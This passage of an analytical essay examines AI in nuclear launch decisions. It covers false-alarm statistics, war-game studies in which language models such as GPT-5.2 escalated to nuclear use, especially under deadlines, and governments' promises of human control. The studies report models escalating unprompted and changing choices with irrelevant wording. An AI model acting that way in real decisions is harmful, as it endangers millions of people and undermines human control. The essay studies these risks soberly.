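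Accounts differ on how dangerous the false alarms were. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's audit office, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the columnist Peter Huessy rejects the claim that the false alarms nearly led to war. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alarm. According to the Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan replied that officers might have reacted more drastically if relations had been tense or a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment.

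### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a state faces one attack every 100 years, and that its system detects 99 per cent of attacks but also gives one false alarm every 10 years. Over 1,000 years, the system would give an average of 9.9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

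The table shows what happens as false alarms become rarer. The last two columns assume that a machine launches at every alarm.

| One false alarm every | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of an unprovoked launch in 50 years, one state | Same, nine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 years | 91% | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 0.5% | 4% |

An AI that cut false alarms from one in 10 years to one in 1,000 would let a human leader take each alarm much more seriously. But if all nine nuclear states let such a system launch their missiles automatically, there would be more than a one in three chance of an unprovoked nuclear launch within 50 years. If a mistaken war were a hundred times worse than waiting, a leader would need to be 99 per cent certain that an attack was real, and only the system with one false alarm in 10,000 years would provide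 that certainty.

Nobody knows how often real attacks would come. If they came once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, an alarm from the system in the middle row would be real only half the time. One false alarm in 10 years is also optimistic by historical standards. The United States had at least five between October 1979 and June 1980. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes one in which a warning system reported a missile launch off the coast of Oregon.

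A government would also struggle to prove that its system was good enough. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms came less than once in 1,000 years on average, it would need about 3,000 years of operation without one. Engineers could run simulations much faster, but those would include only the faults they had thought of. In 1980 NORAD suspected that a chip had failed but couldn't make it fail again.

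Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes a false warning much less likely if their errors are independent. Suppose satellites and radar each give one false alarm every 10 years, and each alarm lasts 10 minutes. Their false alarms would overlap by chance about once in 2.6 million years. In practice, the danger would come from causes that affect both, such as a fault in a shared computer, a cyberattack or a real missile on a test flight. An enemy or a third country might also create a false alarm on purpose. AI Frontiers argues that an AI would have to resist this kind of manipulation before anyone could trust it with nuclear decisions, and that developers have found such resistance very hard to achieve. Good performance in peacetime would be little evidence that an AI had it.

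### AI models in nuclear war games

Even after a correct warning, someone must still decide whether to launch or wait, and what to target. Researchers have tested how AI would make these decisions mostly by asking language models to act as leaders, or to advise them, in invented crises. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), in which most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date.

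The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

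Payne's 95 per cent figure is a share of games, although news reports said that the models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Payne uses the figure for two results: the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals, and the share in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it both ways on the same page. Both can be correct, because 20 games out of 21 is 95 per cent. Payne's figures for each model imply that 32 of the 42 players used a tactical weapon at least once. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose tactical weapons or worse in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

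All-out nuclear war happened in three games, but in two of them no player had chosen it. Payne had added random accidents that replaced some nuclear-level moves with moves one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and an accident turned each into all-out war. The LessWrong critique objects that accidents could only escalate a crisis and that there were 46 of them.

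The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this alarming, but conceding would have meant losing territory, which determined the score.

Payne's most important result for a launch decision is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. Deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other differences between the scenarios. But an incoming missile also sets a deadline, and a model that looked cautious in ordinary testing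 might behave very differently with ten minutes left.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much lower rates of nuclear use. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to choose from fixed options in 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

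The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that adds some randomness to the answers. A military could reduce the randomness to make the answers repeatable, but they could still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

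The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An adviser who knew Pakistan's policy might reasonably give it different advice. But a model's advice could also reflect a country's reputation rather than the details of the crisis.

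Details with no strategic meaning can also change some models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a board-game scenario in which only one country has nuclear weapons and launching them guarantees victory. The instructions mention neither civilians nor morality. Five models launched in nearly every version. In a version where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The other instructions were the same and stayed in English. The scenario is a poor test of judgement about war, since its rules make launching the winning move and rule out retaliation, but it can show whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's decision.

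More realistic scenarios produce less dramatic results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of American strategy in a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war with China and Russia in 2035. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and ran the scenarios hundreds of times. When nuclear use happened, it was usually limited and tended to begin when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival was at stake. Keay thinks abstract games like Payne's offer little insight into real escalation.

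None of these studies gives a failure rate for a system that a military might build. The models were general-purpose chatbots with no classified data and no training for the job. A command system could have a much narrower task and years of testing. Its builders would still have to show that deadlines, wording and language didn't change its decisions, because all three changed the decisions of at least some models tested. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists.

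### People under the same pressure

People might not do better. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts a participant in the president's place. Early-warning systems report nuclear missiles heading for the United States, and the participant has 15 minutes to respond. The available retaliatory strikes would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

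Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation in late 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. In a Guardian report that ISPR reprinted as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. In a seminar announcement from the program, the two wrote that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally with missiles on the way.

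The participants weren't presidents, and they knew nobody would die. The list of options may also have pushed them towards a strike. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed explicitly, but most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. Weiner and Kütt's *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025) provides transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, so other researchers can study how participants decided.

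At least one senior official came close to recommending retaliation during a false alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting the launch of roughly 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. According to a colleague's memoir, he was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he planned to phone the president, a third caller told him that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 1980.

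An earlier survey using an Iran scenario much like Slovic and Lin's found even more public support for a nuclear strike. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that about 56 per cent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 people and 48 per cent approved of one that would kill two million, according to Scientific American. Compared with the under 2 per cent in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, these figures are only weak evidence that AI models are more restrained than people, because the scenarios were completely different and the survey asked about approval of one strike, while the models had five options.

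Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers and want future researchers to collect them. The nearest comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and national security experts play the same US–China crisis game. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options and used early models. Running Weiner and Kütt's scenario with current models would be an obvious next step.

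The human record with real alarms is reassuring but short. Six false alarms, five American ones and Petrov's, ended without a launch. That result is statistically compatible with people failing as often as 39 per cent of the time, so it is too little evidence to show that people are safe. A few years without an error would likewise be too little to show that a machine is safe.

### No nuclear war to learn from

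AI Frontiers points out that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. The only nuclear attacks were on Japan in 1945, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The shortage is much worse for judging whether to launch than for recognising an attack. Engineers have plenty of data on real rocket plumes and radar tracks from test flights and space launches, although they have none from a large attack with jamming and damaged sensors.

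A model deciding on a launch would learn from substitutes for real cases, such as doctrine, histories of crises, novels and war games, which carry their writers' assumptions. Payne suggests his models may have treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable because so much Cold War strategic writing did. He also warns against reading too much into 80 years without nuclear use. We have only seen crises that ended peacefully, so we can't tell how strong the taboo against nuclear weapons would be under worse pressure.

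Simulation can produce any amount of data, but nuclear war, unlike Go, has no rule that defines winning. The designer of a nuclear simulation would have to decide how to score a destroyed city, a lost province or the deaths of millions of foreigners, and the AI would learn to act on those scores. The scoring in Payne's games, for example, gave players a reason to escalate.

Keay argues that simulations can still help strategists explore possible paths because there is so little human evidence. He says that exercises with human players also found nuclear use most likely when a side was losing a regional war. This supports his model less than it seems to, because the model had already received lessons from war games. The model and the exercises may agree only because they drew on the same ideas.

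### What better AI would change

The models in all these studies are no longer the strongest. By late 2026, AI systems had made rapid gains in mathematics, programming and scientific research, and the next generation may not have the same faults.

These gains weaken the reliability objection most when the task is recognising an attack. A capable AI could check every sensor separately, find out whether anyone was running a test, look up announced missile launches and explain within seconds why an alarm didn't make sense. That would have helped during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But an adversary could still try to deceive it, and officers might come to accept its conclusions without checking them.

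AI has improved fastest in fields where someone can check the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. That progress helps less with the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because nobody can check whether launching was the right choice without living through the war, and perhaps not even then. A more capable AI might reason better about an enemy's likely reaction, but a government would have no track record from which to judge how much better.

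AI Frontiers goes further and argues that the main obstacle is political rather than technical. It says nuclear use will always be a political decision, and that leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. It also expects public outrage, citing a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". That figure could change as AI improves, and public opinion matters little in a dictatorship. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, which found none about nuclear decisions. Those requests were public, though, so a secret project wouldn't appear among them.

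The argument about leaders' confidence is stronger, because it would hold even if an AI judged better than the president. A president who believed the AI's judgement was better would have good reason to consult it, but he could still make the decision himself. He would then keep his ability to back down and his control over the arsenal, and people would still know whom to hold responsible. Better judgement is therefore a poor reason to let an AI launch. AI Frontiers says leaders are unlikely to follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, though a leader with no firm view and only a few minutes to decide might well follow it.

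The LessWrong critique suggests instead giving AI a veto that could stop a human launch but never start one. A malfunction could then no longer cause a war, but an enemy who fooled the system could prevent retaliation, and a leader would no longer have final authority to launch. The political objections to automatic launch would also apply to a veto.

Improved AI would matter most if no leader were left to decide, because the decision would otherwise fall to an officer in a bunker who might not know who had attacked. A leader choosing between the AI and the officer in peacetime would have to trust one of them without being able to test either under those conditions.

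## What governments have promised about human control

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will, or should, control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France also promise human involvement in some steps around that decision, while China, India and Pakistan have spoken only about the decision itself. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against a UN resolution on the subject in December 2025, and none made a promise of its own during the debate.

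| State | Main statements | What they cover | Vote on UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 2022 posture review; November 2024, with China; October 2025, with Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision (2022 and 2025); the decision only (2024) | Against |
| **Britain** | October 2025, with the United States and France | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Against |
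| **France** | October 2025, with the United States and Britain | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Against |
| **China** | November 2024, with the United States | The decision only | Abstained |
| **India** | November 2025 | The decision only | Abstained |
| **Pakistan** | October 2025 | The decision only | Abstained |
| **Russia** | No promise in its explanation of vote, October 2025 | – | Against |
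| **Israel** | Did not explain its vote | – | Against |
| **North Korea** | Did not explain its vote | – | Against |

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress later stated more narrowly, in the defense authorization act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

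President Trump rejects most international rules on AI, but his administration has repeated the promise made by its Democratic predecessor. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN for all three Western nuclear powers, commits them to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

In a joint statement on 16 November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that China and the United States would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is the only promise in the table that two rivals made together, and it does not mention warning, planning or communications. China did not repeat the promise when it explained its UN vote a year later. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate spoke instead of "people-centered" military AI and of keeping nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable.

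Pakistan's delegate told the same meeting that decisions on using nuclear weapons "should only be taken by humans". India (2025) said that such decisions "would be taken by humans". Pakistan committed itself to slightly less, because it was saying how every state should behave, while India was describing its own conduct. But each statement was a single sentence in a speech about many resolutions, so the difference in wording may be accidental.

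Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise how it would control them. Israel and North Korea both explained their votes on other nuclear resolutions that week, but Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists neither among the states that explained their vote on this one in its *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). North Korea's 2022 law puts Kim Jong Un in charge of nuclear weapons but contains no promise about AI.

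### What the promises would still allow

Lowther and McGiffin describe an automatic mode that a president would switch on in a crisis. A government that had promised only human control over "the decision" could argue that this mode kept the promise, because the president made the decision by switching the system on.

The Western wording is harder to evade. It would require a person to take part both in judging whether an attack is real, which informs the decision, and in sending the launch message, which executes it. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical", and an officer watching a screen might count as "involvement".

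"Human control" can also mean either that weapons may fire only if a person approves, or that they may fire unless a person objects. If an officer had 60 seconds to respond and an explosion had just cut his link to the system, the missiles would launch under the second rule but not the first. The American phrase "in the loop" normally means that a person must approve, but the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani statements don't specify either rule.

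Most of the promises also don't specify which human must decide. An American general acting on delegated authority, a British submarine captain or an officer in the Soviet bunker would satisfy them, so a promise of human control is no evidence that an elected leader will decide, in Pakistan or anywhere else. If a promise covers only the decision itself, a leader who decided in name only would also satisfy it.

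### Resolution 80/23

Mexico began consultations on a UN resolution in July 2025. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined six nuclear-armed states in voting against. In the text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly did four things:

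- It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
- It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to report voluntarily on how they carry those policies out, within the limits of national security.
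- It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It put the subject on the provisional agenda for its session in late 2026.

The resolution goes further than any of the national promises because it covers whole command systems and asks governments to publish how they keep control. But it is not legally binding, and it leaves some doubt about who should publish, because diplomats usually use "nuclear-weapon states" for the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

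Mexico had already made concessions to win support. It told the committee that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted how much less ambitious the text had become, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

### Why four major powers voted against it

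The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection was reasonable, since the preamble mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but none for early warning or communications.

That objection doesn't fully explain a vote against, though. Australia also wanted more about the opportunities but voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, yet abstained, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

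The vote on a broader resolution on military AI supports that explanation for Britain and France. The Assembly adopted it on the same day by 167 votes to 5, and neither country voted against it or abstained. They seem willing to discuss military AI at the UN as long as the discussion doesn't involve their nuclear command systems.

The United States voted against both resolutions, so it probably had a further motive. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that it had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. The United States explained its change of position by saying that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It repeated its promise of human control when explaining its vote on nuclear command, so that vote was not a sign that it wants to let machines launch nuclear weapons.

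Russia objected to the forum because it wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It also objected to the timing, arguing that states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be "speculative" and open to different interpretations.

Russia is right that the terms are vague. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also complained that the text did not address what human control of nuclear weapons requires. But Russia could have explained how it understood the terms, and it didn't. Its silence matters more than Israel's because Russia already has Perimeter, which one of its developers says can work without a final human decision.

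### Why China, India and Pakistan abstained

China found "commendable elements" in the resolution but thought it put too much weight on the risks of military AI. It also thought nuclear command was too sensitive to include. India said that AI might improve nuclear command, that states did not yet agree on what the main concepts meant, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Neither country objected to human control over the launch decision.

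Pakistan's abstention is more surprising, because it had urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse human control only months earlier. One of the two reasons its delegate gave was that the resolution was too narrow, since AI outside the nuclear command system can also cause escalation. He mentioned decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems "in regions where nuclear weapons exist", which in practice means India. Pakistan's defence minister had made a similar complaint to the Security Council in September, as Dawn reported.

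Pakistan objected that the resolution covered too few weapons. It also said the resolution asked for too much disclosure, because the text ignored differences in how much nuclear-armed states reveal about their command systems.

Pakistan's votes on individual paragraphs make its position clearer. The committee voted separately on two, and Pakistan supported both. One describes the technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunctions, intrusion and false outputs. The other puts the subject on the next year's agenda. Pakistan therefore accepted the description of the danger and wanted the discussion to continue. The committee did not vote separately on the demand for control over whole command systems or on the request to publish policies, so Pakistan could not vote against those paragraphs alone.

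This mostly resolves the apparent conflict. A state can believe that only humans should decide to launch and still reject oversight of every command system or refuse to publish how its own system works. Pakistan's military already calls one of its command systems "fully automated", and a broad commitment would invite questions about what that term means.

However, Pakistan could have voted in favour and explained its reservations afterwards, as it did the same day with resolutions on verifying disarmament and on a nuclear-weapon-free southern hemisphere. Its objections to the AI resolution must have mattered more, probably because this resolution concerned its own command system. It is unclear from Pakistan's explanation whether it wanted to protect secrets, keep the option of using more AI, or put pressure on India.

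*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. South Asia is an example of this rivalry. Pakistan also abstained that day on a resolution about reducing nuclear danger, saying that the resolution's main sponsor was increasing the danger in the region.

### The call from the ban-treaty conference

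A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

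Almost 150 countries attended the conference, including observers and states that have signed but not ratified the treaty. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, so no country with a nuclear command system was there to respond to the call. The United States, Britain and France had already told the UN that the treaty does not change their legal obligations, and India and Pakistan say it does not bind them either.

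Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. Her examples were a British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law for test victims. Outsiders can see both changes, and courts can enforce them. It would be much harder to change launch software through the same kind of pressure, because the public would not know whether the change had happened.

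### What a promise is worth

A promise of human control is informative only if a state that intended to break it would be less likely to make it. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a state has no automatic launch mode. Suppose also that 95 per cent of states without such a mode would promise human control, and that 80 per cent of states with one would promise it anyway because nobody could check. The promise would then raise the analysts' estimate only to about 83 per cent.

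On the same assumptions, a refusal to promise would lower the estimate to 50 per cent, so analysts would learn much more from silence than from a promise. In practice they learn less from silence than this figure suggests, because states such as Israel have other reasons to stay silent. A vote against the resolution is also weak evidence of bad intentions, since three of the states that opposed it repeated their own promises.

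Checking whether a state kept such a promise would be extremely hard. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the same computers could run a program that waits for an officer's approval or one that doesn't. A state could show inspectors the first program and install the second after they left. Inspections would also require states to open their most secret systems to foreigners, and China and Pakistan objected even to a request for voluntary disclosure.

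A state whose command system has both a manual and an automatic mode could also keep its promise for decades, then break it within an hour by switching modes. Leaders would be most tempted to do that in a crisis, when they feared an attack on the capital and cared least about their reputation at the UN.

Still, the promise makes it harder for a state to use automation for the kind of nuclear blackmail that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. A government that had promised human control could not announce an automatic launch system without admitting that it had broken its word, and other states might find it easier to agree on sanctions. The promise does much less to stop a state from building a dead hand in secret, as the Soviet Union did.

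A shared norm can also give people inside a government grounds to question decisions. An engineer told to connect warning software directly to the launch system could point to the national policy and ask for written authority. A legislator could ask at a hearing whether a new program complied with the policy. Such challenges are likely to be most effective in the United States, where Congress has put part of the principle into law and controls funding. They would have little effect in North Korea, and in Pakistan their effect would depend largely on whether officers were willing to question the army chief.

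Rivals can also use the norm to question each other. China and the United States could ask each other whether their 2024 statement covers a system that a leader switches on in advance, and both could answer without revealing any code. Officials could lie, but they would have to prepare the lie and keep it consistent with what their own officers said and did.

### Making the promise harder to break

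One practical safeguard is a fail-safe review, in which a government searches its nuclear forces and command systems for ways a mistaken or unauthorised launch could happen. The United States carried out one under the first President Bush, and Congress ordered another in the defense authorization act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, has urged other nuclear-armed states to do the same.

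A review of this kind avoids the main difficulty with verification because no foreigner needs access. Governments also have their own reason to conduct one, since no leader wants a fault or an intruder to start a war. Reviewers could trace every route a launch order can take to a missile and check whether software could complete any of them without human action. The results would stay secret, so a review would reassure the government more than its rivals. But a state could announce that it had carried one out and list the questions it asked, which is the sort of voluntary report the General Assembly requested.

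States could also agree on a working definition of human control, as Russia's objection implies they should. RSIS lists what is still open, including what counts as oversight and how anyone can be held accountable when so much is secret. A useful definition would have to settle at least these points:

- **Silence:** if nobody responds, the system must not launch.
- **Timing:** the human decision must come after the warning of an attack, so that switching a system on in advance doesn't count.
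- **Evidence:** the person deciding must have some information that did not pass through the same software.
- **Authority:** the state must name who may decide, including who takes over if the leader is dead.

The rule on timing would exclude Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, and the rule on silence would exclude a system that only lets an officer object. The rule on evidence would be the hardest to meet in South Asia, where a leader might have less than a minute to look at the evidence. States are also unlikely to agree on the rule about authority, because a published line of succession would give an enemy a list of people to kill. They could keep the names secret and promise only that such a list exists.

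A government could also make the promise physically harder to break by having no cable or radio link between the warning computers and the equipment that sends launch orders. Automating the launch would then take engineers days or weeks, and more people would have to know about it. Outsiders might still never find out, but a frightened leader could no longer automate the launch just by flipping a switch.
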